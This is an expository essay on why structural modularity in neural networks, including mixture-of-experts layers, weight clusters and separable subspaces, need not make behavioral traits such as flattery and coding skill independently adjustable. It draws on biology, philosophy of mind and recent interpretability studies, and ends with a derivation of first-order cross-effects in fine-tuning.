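# Why structural modularity in neural networks need not make behavioral traits independent

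## The argument from separate parts to separate traits

A neural network is structurally modular to the degree that its units or weights form groups with many connections inside them and few between them, or groups that are used on different inputs. Even when such groups are real, the network's behaviors may not be separable, because whether two behaviors change together also depends on how the groups affect one another and on what training or selection changes. If one part of a chatbot produces flattery and another produces skill at programming, it is natural to infer that a developer could reduce the flattery without affecting the programming. Biologists have made the same kind of inference about genes and organs, and philosophers of mind about mental faculties.

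### Weights, blocks and the residual stream

A neural network is a large function with adjustable numbers called weights. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by matrices of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the result. During training, a program measures the error of the network's output on some examples, works out how the error would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a later and much shorter round of the same procedure on a chosen set of examples, such as polite answers or solved programming exercises. It can shift all of the weights unless the developer freezes some of them.

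Most large language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table and sends the vectors through a stack of blocks, each with two sublayers. Attention comes first, and mixes in information from earlier positions in the text. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither sublayer replaces the vector that it receives; each adds its output to it. If $x_t$ is the vector at position $t$ on entry to a block, and $N$ is a normalization step that rescales vectors, a common form of the block is

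$$x'_t = x_t + \mathrm{Attn}\big(N(x_1),\dots,N(x_t)\big), \qquad x''_t = x'_t + \mathrm{FFN}\big(N(x'_t)\big).$$

The running vector is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis of the transformer around it. At each position, the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the sublayers have added so far. Each sublayer takes this sum as its input, with no record of which earlier sublayer contributed what. After the last block, an output matrix turns the final sum into a score for every possible next token.

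### The mixture-of-experts layer

The plainest case of a language model in parts is the mixture of experts (MoE). Here many small feed-forward networks, the experts, take the place of the single one in a block, and only a few of them run on each token. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, set out the standard form. A router, which is a small learned map, takes the current vector $x_t$ and produces one score per expert. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $p_{t,i}$ that add up to one. The layer then keeps the set $K_t$ of the $k$ experts with the largest weights, and its output is

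$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{out}}(x_t) = \sum_{i \in K_t} p_{t,i}\,E_i(x_t) \;+\; \sum_{j} E^{(s)}_j(x_t).$$

The first sum adds the outputs of the chosen experts, each multiplied by its router weight. The second covers shared experts, which run on every token but are absent from some designs. Wang and colleagues' models have 128 experts per layer, 127 routed and one shared, with eight active per token. Each model uses about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters for each token.

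Only the feed-forward sublayer is divided into experts. An MoE still has one embedding table, one set of attention weights in each block, one set of normalization steps and one output matrix, and every token passes through them whichever experts the router picks. The standard training objective also has no term that matches experts to behaviors, though an expert might still come to handle only flattery. Besides the prediction error, the objective includes a load-balancing term, $n_r \sum_i \bar f_i \bar P_i$, where $n_r$ is the number of routed experts, $\bar f_i$ the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $\bar P_i$ the average weight that the router gives it. This term pushes the router to use all experts about equally.

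Developers have a practical reason to want separable parts. Wang and colleagues point out that developers cannot isolate, update or improve one capability of an undivided model without retraining and redeploying the whole model.

### What counts as a trait, and as independence

A behavioral trait is a measurable tendency of the whole model over a class of inputs. Flattery is one: put to the model a thousand questions in which the user states a mistaken opinion, and count how often it agrees. Skill at code is another: set it programming problems, and take the share for which its program passes the tests. In symbols, let $\theta$ stand for all the weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's response to input $x$, $D_j$ for the class of inputs that belongs to trait $j$, and $s_j$ for the score of a response. Then

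$$T_j(\theta) = \text{average over } x \text{ in } D_j \text{ of } s_j\big(f_\theta(x)\big).$$

The trait is a function of all the network's weights. Some weights may not affect it, but that would be an empirical finding about a particular network and does not follow from the trait's definition.

Traits are independent here if a developer can change each one without changing the others. In psychology, Sternberg (1999) uses a criterion of the same form, counting two parts of a mental process as modular when they are separately modifiable, meaning that one factor changes part A but not part B, and another changes B but not A. Meeting this criterion for flattery and coding ability would take two interventions, one for each trait, both without cross-effects. A cross-effect is a change in one trait caused by training, editing or selecting for another. Ruling out cross-effects requires a measure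 sensitive enough to detect them, and a code test of fifty problems can easily miss a loss of several percentage points.

### The four premises

The inference from separate parts to separate traits needs four premises:

1. The weights divide into groups.
2. Each trait comes from one group, and different traits come from different groups.
3. A change confined to one group leaves the rest of the computation as it was.
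4. Training or selection for a trait changes only that trait's group.

Therefore the traits change independently.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model against flattery. By premise 4, only the flattery group's weights change. By premise 3, the rest of the network still computes what it did before, and by premise 2, the rest includes whatever produces the model's code. So the code stays as good as it was.

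Only premise 1 is about structure, and it is the only one an engineer can guarantee by designing the architecture. Premise 3 must hold for group B's outputs as well as its weights. If a change touches only group A, group B's weights trivially keep their values, but its outputs also depend on its inputs, which in a transformer arrive through a residual stream that group A may already have added to. Premise 4 covers two different procedures. Fine-tuning changes weights inside one model. Selection means training several versions and keeping one, such as the one that flatters least, with all its weights and any peculiarities unrelated to flattery.

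### Where the argument gets its appeal

Part of the argument's appeal is that separate adjustment makes search faster. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly must expect to go through half of the $100^{10}$ possibilities, which is fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time in about 500 tries. A developer who could fix flattery, then work on code without ever having to return to flattery, would have the same advantage. But the dials of a working safe are just as separate, so their separateness can't be what makes the defective safe easier to open. It is easier to open because each click depends on only one dial.

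Simon also gave the standard account of parts that are almost independent. In a nearly decomposable system, the interactions among subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfect outer insulation, well-insulated walls between the rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If temperatures start out uneven throughout the building, the cubicles within a room reach nearly the same temperature after several hours, while the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the whole building is almost uniform. So each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

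Simon's result has two conditions that matter for neural networks. First, heat must flow much more slowly between rooms than within them, so showing independence requires knowing how strongly the rooms interact, not just which rooms there are. Second, the independence is temporary. A network whose groups interact only weakly might pass a test for cross-effects after a brief fine-tuning run and fail it after a long one. Simon's result suggests this possibility but does not establish it, because the result concerns systems with fixed rates of exchange, like the heat-flow equations.

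The corresponding idea in biology concerns pleiotropy, in which one heritable (or, in a network, trainable) factor affects several traits. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, begin with an experiment on fruit flies. When researchers switched on the gene *eyeless* in the wrong tissues, the flies grew extra eyes, complete with cornea and photoreceptors, on their wings, legs and antennae. One signal had produced a whole organ in a new place, with the relations among its parts intact. Wagner and Altenberg argue that such complex systems can improve step by step only if, on average, an improvement in one part does not undo what selection has already achieved in another. A modular map from genes to traits meets this condition. In their diagram, three genes act mainly on traits A to D, which serve one function, and three other genes act mainly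 on traits E to G, which serve another. Few genes' effects cross between the two groups.

Wagner and Altenberg's result is the best case for wanting modularity, but it does not quite support the argument about networks. They define modularity as a property of the map from genes to traits, so a system that is modular in their sense has nearly independent groups of traits by definition. A network's structural modularity is a property of its wiring, or of which parts run on which inputs. Applying their result to a network therefore requires showing that the map from weights to traits has the same divisions. Citing it for a mixture-of-experts model just because the model has experts confuses the two meanings of "modular".

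Wagner and Altenberg also draw a distinction that applies well to neural networks, between variation, the differences actually present among individuals, and variability, the propensity to vary. Independence of traits is a matter of variability. Flattery and coding skill might be correlated across all the models on the market because the same companies work hard on both, yet a developer might still be able to adjust either one alone in any given model. Conversely, two traits can be uncorrelated across models even if a developer can't adjust one without changing the other. Wagner and Altenberg thought that modular maps in animals were most likely a product of evolution and so needed explaining, but that the existing models of how they evolved could not yet be judged for plausibility. Altenberg returned to the conceptual difficulties in *Modularity in Evolution* (2005), where he argued that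 modularity brings no advantage unless the directions in which traits can vary also line up with the directions of selection.

In the philosophy of mind, "massive modularity" is the thesis that the mind consists entirely of modules, including the parts that reason and plan. Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, starts from the everyday sense of "module", in which the owner of a hi-fi system can replace one component with a different version and leave the rest unchanged. His main argument, as reconstructed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), is that evolution builds organisms incrementally, that complex systems built this way need separately modifiable and functionally autonomous components, and that the human mind is such a system. Carruthers (2008) traces this line of thought back to Simon. It infers modules from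 the need for separate change, whereas the argument about networks infers separate change from modules, so even a complete success for Carruthers would not settle the argument about networks. *Structural flaws (2008)* also objects to his argument on the grounds that a modular mind is not necessarily the best design, and that the best design need not be the one that evolved.

### How the premises come apart

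In some cases, a nervous system has distinguishable parts but one of the further premises fails. In *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, Woodward and Cowie criticize the assumption that each trait has its own group of parts, which they call the one-to-one assumption. One mechanism may serve two tasks, as when the processes that identify objects also yield information about depth, and one task may need several mechanisms, as depth perception does. Anderson and Finlay (2014), in *Allocating structure to function*, grant that separately modifiable modules, free of pleiotropy, can look like an elegant design, but report that nervous systems mostly do not have it. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose neurons researchers can identify one by one, the same sensory cells can make the animal avoid something or gather with other worms, depending on whether a link to another group of neurons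 is working.

MoE models give some reason for the same doubt. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of a standard MoE's experts that seemed most relevant to each subject, the model's scores on subject exams fell by about 10 percentage points. The experts were separate by construction, but competence in each subject was apparently spread beyond the selected quarter. Some of the loss may also have come from forcing tokens onto experts that the router would not have chosen.

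Woodward and Cowie's discussion of the macaque visual system is relevant to the premise that a local change leaves the rest of the computation alone. The system has about 32 cortical areas with different specialties. Anatomists have traced 197 linkages among them, roughly 40 percent of those possible, and most run in both directions. Areas with distinct specialties can therefore have many routes by which to influence each other. The count does not measure the strength of any linkage, so it cannot be used to determine how far a change in one area would spread.

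Woodward and Cowie use the number of lungs as an example of a trait that selection cannot change in isolation. Skin color can evolve with little change in the rest of an organism, but the number of lungs depends on the genes and developmental mechanisms that govern bilateral symmetry, and changing those would alter much else. The two lungs are separate organs, yet they share a developmental cause. Woodward and Cowie conclude that being separately damageable, closed to outside information and separately evolvable are distinct properties of a part, and that none implies another. Evidence about brains and lungs does not show what happens in a transformer, but one sound counterexample is enough to show that separate parts do not logically imply separate traits.

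The failure of a premise also doesn't prove that traits are tied together. Carruthers expects modules to share parts, and notes that damage to some of the links in a system can still be selective when the shared parts survive. By the same reasoning, some change to a network may shift one trait and not another, even if both depend on the same weights. Without all four premises, whether traits are independent remains an open question that only measurements on actual networks can settle.

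Measures of structural modularity and functional specialization test whether the groups exist and whether each has its own job (premises 1 and 2). Edits to a specified subset of weights, together with the paths through the residual stream, attention and the router, test whether a local change has only local effects (premise 3). Superposed features and common upstream representations also bear on premise 2, since they can give two traits a common source inside the network. Premise 4 needs separate tests for fine-tuning on narrow sets of examples and for selection among whole models. The theory of correlated response from animal and plant breeding applies to selection among whole models. Architectures designed to keep behaviors apart test all four premises together.

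## Structural modularity and functional specialization

Premise 2, that each trait has its own group of weights, depends on what each group learns to do during training. Functional specialization is the degree to which a part of a network does one sub-task and is unnecessary for others. If structural modularity reliably produced functional specialization, a developer could tell whether premise 2 holds from how the network is connected. Testing whether it does requires measuring both modularity and specialization.

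### Measuring structure with Q

The usual measure of structural modularity, called Q, comes from network theory. It starts from a proposed division of the neurons into groups and compares two fractions: the fraction of connections that lie inside groups, and the fraction that would lie inside them if someone rewired the network at random while leaving each neuron with the same number of connections. In symbols,

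$$Q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i,j}\big(A_{ij}-P_{ij}\big)\,\delta(g_i,g_j),$$

where $M$ is the total number of connections, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ connects to neuron $j$ and 0 if not, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of that connection after random rewiring. The last factor is 1 if the two neurons belong to the same group and 0 if they don't.

Two equal modules make the formula easy to work out. Suppose that each module has $n$ neurons with all $n^2$ possible internal connections, and that a fraction $p$ of the $n^2$ possible connections runs from each module to the other. The network then has $2n^2 + 2pn^2$ connections, of which $2n^2$ are internal, so the internal fraction is $1/(1+p)$. Random rewiring would leave half of them internal. Therefore

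$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p}-\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

For two equal groups, Q is 0 when every possible cross-connection exists and 0.5, its maximum, when none does. If 11 percent of the possible cross-connections exist, Q is about 0.40, or four fifths of the maximum. With $g$ equal groups the maximum is $1-1/g$, so a Q of 0.5 means perfect separation for two groups but not for ten.

In modules of 25 neurons, 11 percent still amounts to 69 connections in each direction, nearly three per neuron. Cutting the 69 to a single connection raises Q only from 0.40 to just under 0.50. Networks in the top fifth of the scale can therefore differ greatly in how much can pass between their modules.

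### Two modules and two digits

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks of this form to test whether structural modularity leads to specialization. Each network had two modules of 25 neurons. The modules were recurrent, meaning that the neurons in each one feed back into one another over several time steps. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. If the two digits were both odd or both even, the network had to name one of them, and otherwise it had to name the other. The task was very well suited to a division of labor, because each module could recognize its own digit and needed only one bit from the other module, namely whether the other digit was odd or even.

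They froze the trained network and measured specialization in three ways. For probing, they trained a new classifier to read each digit from the activity of one module alone. For ablation, they trained a classifier to read the digits from both modules together, then blanked out one module and recorded how much accuracy fell for each digit. For correlation, they held one digit fixed, varied the other, and compared the module's internal states across the resulting pairs of images.

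Each method scores how strongly module $m$ is linked to digit $k$, and Béna and Goodman rescale the scores so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. A module's specialization $F^m$ is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second. The network's specialization is $F = |F^1 - F^2|/2$, which reaches 1 only if each module is linked perfectly to its own digit and not at all to the other. Suppose a probe on either module identifies that module's own digit with 90 percent accuracy and the other digit with 70 percent. Chance is 10 percent, so the rescaled scores are 0.89 and 0.67, and $F$ is 0.22. Each module can therefore favor its own digit and still carry most of the information about the other digit.

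The ablation measure is a graded form of double dissociation, an older test from the study of brain injuries. In a double dissociation, removing part 1 harms function A but spares B, and removing part 2 harms B but spares A. Researchers look for both results because if only A is ever harmed, A may just be the harder task, which almost any damage would affect first. Béna and Goodman cite earlier work showing that even double dissociations can mislead when parts are removed one at a time. For instance, if two parts can substitute for each other, removing either one alone may cause no loss, and both will look unnecessary.

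In the digit networks, specialization stayed weak even when Q was above 0.4. All three measures rose steeply only as Q approached 0.5, when almost no cross-connections were left. The networks performed above chance throughout, so a failure to learn the task does not explain the weak specialization. Because the three measures agreed, the result is also less likely to come from one measure failing to detect a division of labor.

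Béna and Goodman then varied the conditions:

- **Shared inputs.** When both modules received both images, specialization dropped substantially. It reappeared mainly when the modules were so small that neither could recognize both digits.
- **Correlated inputs.** When the two digits were often the same, specialization failed to develop, because information about one digit was already information about the other. When the modules received letters from two separate sets, it was stronger.
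- **Scarce resources.** Fewer neurons per module and fewer connections between modules both favored specialization, though how much depended on the rest of the architecture.

The output stage also affected specialization. When each module had its own output and the more confident one determined the answer, one module often made most of the decisions. That module had to carry information about both digits, so it scored low on specialization. Béna and Goodman concede that having one module decide while the other supplies context could count as a division of labor that their measures don't capture.

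These tiny networks were trained on an artificial task, and the result does not give a threshold for larger ones, but it does refute the general claim that clear modules will specialize. In a mixture-of-experts language model, all the experts in a layer receive vectors from the same residual stream, which resembles the shared-input case, and the subjects and styles in ordinary text are heavily correlated. If the digit results carry over at all, they give little reason to expect the experts to specialize cleanly.

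### Why sparse connections still carry influence

A small number of direct connections can still give one module influence over the whole of another. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the states of the two modules. Leaving aside the nonlinear function, one time step multiplies them by a block matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} h_1 \\ h_2 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} A & C \\ D & B \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} h_1 \\ h_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

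The matrices $A$ and $B$ contain the dense connections within the modules, and $C$ and $D$ contain the sparse connections between them. After three steps, the effect of module 1 on module 2 includes the term $BDA$. Suppose $D$ has a single nonzero entry, so only one of the 625 possible connections from module 1 to module 2 exists. $BDA$ will still generally have no zero entries, so this one connection links all 625 pairs of neurons. A signal from any neuron in module 1 spreads through that module, crosses the connection, and spreads through module 2.

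The single connection limits capacity. $BDA$ has rank one, so only one number can cross by this route in each step. That would be enough to convey whether a digit is odd or even, but would make it hard to convey a whole image. With 69 connections the limit practically disappears, since a module of 25 neurons has only 25 numbers to send. Béna and Goodman do not put it this way, but it fits their results, in which specialization appeared when capacity was very low, not when direct connections were merely uncommon.

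Their measurements over time fit as well. In a version of the network with a common output, specialization collapsed as soon as the modules exchanged information over many connections. It then fell no further if the images were static, but kept falling if the images carried fresh noise at each step, which made continued exchange useful. A module's specialization therefore depended partly on when they measured it.

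A network may not use every path it contains, since training could leave the weights along a path close to zero. But counting direct connections can't establish that two groups are isolated from each other. The experts within one layer of a transformer, for example, have no direct connections to one another and interact only through the shared stream.

### Training for separate clusters

Research on clusters in ordinary trained networks predates these experiments. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan and colleagues compared trained image classifiers with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer, to control for the fact that any unevenness in the weights produces some apparent clustering. They also found ways to train simple networks to be more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. At about the same time, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber used trainable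 masks over a network's weights to look for functional modules. Béna and Goodman cite that work for the point that networks with specialized parts do not always reuse them when a new task combines familiar pieces.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, extended the approach to language models. They first divided pre-trained models into clusters and found that the clusters interacted heavily with one another. They then added a "clusterability loss" to the training objective, a term that pushes the network toward clusters that do not interact. They applied the method to image classifiers, small transformers that learn modular addition, and language models.

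Golechha and colleagues used automated interpretability tools and found that the method can produce more modular models with smaller circuits that do not overlap. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a given task.

This is the most favorable evidence for premise 2 so far. It is compatible with the digit experiments, since a penalty on all interaction pushes a network toward the extreme end of the scale, where Béna and Goodman also saw specialization appear. But a circuit for one task need not cover a whole behavioral trait. Two questions that both test for flattery might need different circuits, and one circuit might serve questions about both flattery and code. Premise 2 requires a stable match between clusters and whole classes of input, which small, separate circuits do not establish by themselves.

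### What the experts in a mixture do

Mixture-of-experts models are divided into experts by design. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the experts in three such models specialize in subjects such as mathematics or law. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each question, they recorded the weights that the router in each layer gave to all the experts at the last token. They then averaged these weights over each domain to get each expert's share of the routing in that domain.

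They then looked for experts that are relied on across domains. To qualify, an expert had to rank among the top $k$ in more than 80 percent of the domains, where $k$ is again the number of active routed experts. Of those that qualified, they kept the ones that no other candidate beat on both average rank and consistency of rank. They call this group the layer's standing committee. The table shows its size and its share of the total routing weight in one early, one middle and one late layer of each model.

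| Model | Routed experts per layer (active per token) | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 (6) | 4 experts, 66.3% | 3 experts, 60.7% | 4 experts, 70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 (8) | 4 experts, 54.0% | 5 experts, 67.0% | 3 experts, 50.9% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 (8) | 3 experts, 43.9% | 2 experts, 29.7% | 3 experts, 44.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, committees consistently capture the majority of the routing weight, but in all three of the OLMoE layers they receive less than half. The weight is still concentrated, with 2 of the 64 experts in OLMoE's middle layer receiving almost 30 percent of it. Committees formed among DeepSeek-V2-Lite's routed experts even though its developers had added two shared experts to handle common work and free the others to specialize.

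The lists of top experts were much the same across domains. The overlap between two domains' lists, meaning the number of experts on both divided by the number on either, averaged about 0.87 in each model. Two lists of eight that differ by one expert have an overlap of 0.78, so most pairs must have been identical or nearly so. Some of this agreement may come from the exam format, because if multiple-choice prompts end in the same few words whatever the subject, a measurement at the last token will partly reflect those words. Membership also depends on the number of active experts. When Wang, Xu and colleagues ran OLMoE with six active experts instead of eight, only 39 percent of the original committee members remained.

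The paper tested whether the committees matter to the output by suppressing the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of correct answers fell from 39 percent to 12 percent for an early layer, 9 percent for a middle one and 3 percent for a late one. Guessing among four options would give about 25 percent, so the model lost more than subject knowledge. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3 percent to between 36 and 38 percent. The paper acknowledges that the test lacks a comparison with random experts, or with other experts that the router uses equally often. Removing any group of experts that carries most of a layer's routing weight might do similar damage. The result therefore shows that the model needs these experts, but not that the committee has a special function.

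The evidence about what committee members do consists of examples. Words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" went to the same committee experts across domains, while technical terms were spread over many others. Any trait that appears in ordinary sentences would then depend partly on the same few experts. This could also explain why a standard model lost accuracy when Wang, Bhagia and Min removed most of its experts.

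Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, make the strongest case for the opposing view, that single experts have specific functions. Their small models have 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert consists of one input direction $d$ and one output direction $u$. The expert measures how far the current vector points along $d$, passes that number through a nonlinear function, and adds the corresponding multiple of $u$ to the residual stream. Multiplying $u$ by the model's output matrix shows which words the expert makes more likely. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes London, Paris, Berlin and Rome.

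Interventions confirmed some of these readings. Suppressing a time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34 percent on prompts that call for them, and suppressing a place expert lowered the probability of place names by 23 percent on prompts that call for place names. Suppressing a random expert had no effect. When Ternovtsii and Bilak overwrote the output direction of a place expert, the probability of place words fell by 46 percent, while unrelated prompts showed no change. Pushing the router toward a time expert raised the probability of time words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321 percent.

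But suppressing the expert chosen for number words, or the one for connectives such as "moreover", had almost no effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak explain that the router seldom picked those experts on the test prompts. An expert with a readable output can therefore be unnecessary for the words it promotes. They also call the experts monosemantic (having one meaning) "by construction", but when they inspected the experts, they counted about 15 percent as clear specialists and about 65 percent as moderately mixed. A single output direction can raise the scores of unrelated words together.

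The jobs identified for these experts are categories of words, such as times, places, small integers and auxiliary verbs. Even numbers were spread across five clusters of experts, with single digits in one and ordinals like "third" in another. The word "bank" went through almost entirely different experts in a sentence about a river and in one about finance, because the router works from the hidden state and not from the word. A trait such as flattery has no comparable word list. Agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion about history takes different words from agreeing with a mistaken opinion about medicine, and a sincere agreement may use the same words as a flattering one. An expert that a developer can label and control is therefore evidence of functional specialization, but at a much finer grain than premise 2 requires.

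The experts' effects also did not always combine independently. In one test, steering toward a time expert alone raised the probability of time words by 567 percent. Steering toward a place expert in the same layer at the same time reduced that increase to 41 percent. When the second expert was a number expert in a different layer, the increase was 513 percent. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute the interference to the steering method, which shifts the router's input for every expert in the layer, rather than to overlap between the experts themselves.

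### Separate functions without separate neurons

Two functions can also be separate without using separate groups of neurons. A network's hidden state is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Each function might use its own set of directions in that space, called a subspace, with every direction involving many neurons. Someone who examined the neurons individually would find that each takes part in both functions, and might wrongly conclude that the functions are inseparable.

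Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested for this with three increasingly flexible methods. Each applies a matrix $L$ to the hidden state $h$ and cuts the result into three blocks:

$$Lh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\mathrm{rest}}\,].$$

The first two blocks are for functions A and B, and the third holds everything else. In the strictest version, $L$ may only reorder the neurons, so A and B must use different neurons. The second version allows any rotation of the space. The third version allows any invertible linear map, with a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others, so the directions for A and B need not be perpendicular.

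Their clearest test used recurrent networks of 256 neurons, each trained on eleven simple cognitive tasks. They trained $L$ so that a simple readout could perform task A from the first block and task B from the second. Then they ran the network with one block set to zero at every time step and measured accuracy on both tasks. They summarize the outcome in a double dissociation index:

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B),\; 0\big).$$

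Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the accuracy losses on the tasks that the removals target, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the unintended losses on the other task. If the intended losses are 50 and 40 percentage points and the unintended losses are 10 and 5, the index is $0.40 - 0.10 = 0.30$. An index of zero means that the larger unintended loss was at least as large as the smaller intended loss.

The main comparison was between responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli, two tasks that share no computation. In networks whose neurons used the tanh function, which levels off at both ends, removing sets of neurons gave an index of 0.00. The index was 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear map, so the two tasks were largely separable, but not by dividing up the neurons. By a measure of how much each neuron's activity varies in one task compared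 with the other, 30 percent of the tanh neurons still counted as specialized, but removing them also did too much damage to the task they were not specialized for.

In networks with a different activation function, softplus, 74 percent of the neurons counted as specialized, and even removal by neuron gave an index of 0.59. The network size and tasks were the same, so whether function lined up with neurons depended on the activation function, which has nothing to do with dividing the network into modules.

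Saha and colleagues ran several checks to see whether their maps were so flexible that they could separate anything. In networks that had to judge either the motion or the color of a stimulus, the learned maps gave an average index of 0.26. Random maps with the same amount of stretching gave less than 0.001, and maps learned from shuffled targets gave 0.01. The method also failed, as it should, when one task was the other with a delay added, or used the other's core comparison plus a rule for what to attend to. In those cases, the best index across all the linear settings they tried was about 0.05 in softplus networks and practically zero in tanh networks. This second result may matter more for behavioral traits. If flattery and ordinary helpfulness both rely on an estimate of what the user wants, finding a better set of directions may not separate them.

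Saha and colleagues also report separable subspaces for content and style in image models, and for grammar and meaning in language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In their retrieval tests, they took an image or sentence, found its nearest neighbors within one subspace, and counted how many shared the relevant property. In one image model, neighbors in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbors in the content subspace, whereas reordering neurons gave almost no such advantage. This shows that information about style is concentrated in one subspace, but not that removing that subspace would eliminate the model's ability to handle style and leave its other abilities intact. Saha and colleagues name such a removal test as a next step.

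In their own motion-and-color networks, a standard regression method found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal and another that predicted the strength of the color signal, each accounting for about 77 percent of the variance. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network did not depend on those directions to use the information. Because a direction can predict a signal without the network relying on it, the evidence for language models is weaker than the evidence for the recurrent networks.

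Neither structural nor functional modularity implies the other. The digit networks have clear modules but little specialization. The tanh networks are single pools of neurons with no built-in modules, yet two of their tasks are largely separable. Saha and colleagues measured what the neurons do but not how densely they connect, so the wiring may still have clusters of its own. However, Béna and Goodman cite earlier work by Casper, Hod and colleagues in which specialized function emerged without modular structure.

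Premise 2 still fails when the subspaces are separable, because a subspace is not a group of weights. Every weight matrix that takes the hidden state as input or adds to it can act on both subspaces at once. A developer who knows the map $L$ can set one block to zero while the network runs, but can't protect the other function during training just by freezing some of the neurons.

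## Parameter locality and behavioral locality

A developer who freezes most of a network during fine-tuning controls which weights change, but the aim is to control which behaviors change. Premise 3 depends on the assumption that controlling which weights change also controls which behaviors change.

Let $\theta$ be the weights before a change and $\theta'$ the weights after it. The change has parameter locality with respect to a named set of weights $S$ if every weight outside $S$ keeps its old value:

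$$\theta'_i = \theta_i \quad \text{for every } i \notin S.$$

The change has behavioral locality for trait A if it alters A and leaves the other measured traits as they were, up to a small tolerance $\varepsilon_j$ for each:

$$T_A(\theta') \neq T_A(\theta), \qquad |T_j(\theta') - T_j(\theta)| \le \varepsilon_j \ \text{ for every other measured trait } j.$$

Every change is local to the set of all weights, so parameter locality means something only if the developer names $S$ beforehand. Behavioral locality similarly depends on the list of traits, because a change can preserve ten measured traits and alter an eleventh that nobody measured. Since $T_j$ is an average, opposite changes can also cancel. A model that starts to flatter more about history and less about medicine may keep the same flattery score. A stricter definition requires the model's outputs to stay the same on every input in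 $D_j$.

Neither parameter locality nor behavioral locality implies the other, as a network with three weights can show. An upstream weight $u$ feeds two experts with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the input is 1. Behavior A is the output $a = u w_1$, behavior B is the output $b = u w_2$, and all three weights start at 1. Changing only $u$, from 1 to 1.1, raises both outputs to 1.1, so a change that is local in the parameters can still affect both behaviors. A change can also be behaviorally local when it alters every weight. From the same starting values, if $u$ doubles to 2, $w_2$ halves to 0.5 and $w_1$ rises to 1.5, then $a$ rises from 1 to 3 while $b$ stays at 1.

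### The first-order cross-effect

A short calculation gives the cross-effect of one small training step. Let $J_A$ be the matrix of sensitivities of A's outputs to the weights, with one row per output and one column per weight, and let $J_B$ be the same for B. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of A's loss with respect to A's outputs, in other words how the error would change if the outputs moved. By the chain rule, the gradient of A's loss with respect to the weights is $J_A^\top g_A$. Freezing everything outside $S$ amounts to multiplying this gradient by $M_S$, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each weight in $S$ and a 0 for each of the others. With step size $\eta$, the weights then move by

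$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, M_S J_A^\top g_A.$$

For a small step, B's outputs move by approximately $J_B$ times the change in the weights:

$$\Delta b \approx J_B\,\Delta\theta = -\eta\, J_B M_S J_A^\top g_A.$$

If A and B each have a single output, the matrix product reduces to a sum over the trained weights:

$$\Delta b \approx -\eta\, g_A \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial b}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

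So if the step changes A, its first-order effect on B is zero in only two cases. Either no weight in $S$ affects both behaviors, which makes every product in the sum zero, or the positive and negative terms happen to cancel. The first case includes any B that doesn't depend on $S$. The formula has no term for how densely the weights in $S$ connect to one another or how few connections lead out of the group, so a densely connected group with few outside connections may meet one of these conditions but isn't guaranteed to.

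When $S$ includes all the weights, $M_S$ drops out and the product $J_B J_A^\top$ is the neural tangent kernel, introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot et al., 2018). The kernel measures how much the outputs on two inputs depend on the same weights in the same direction. It is positive for a pair of inputs if a small gradient step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. If it is zero, training on one input does not change the output on the other, to first order.

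Training only the weights in $S$ keeps only their terms in the kernel's sum. This partial sum can be larger than the full sum because terms can have opposite signs. If the weights in $S$ contribute $+3$ and the rest contribute $-3$, training the entire network has no first-order effect on B, but training only $S$ does.

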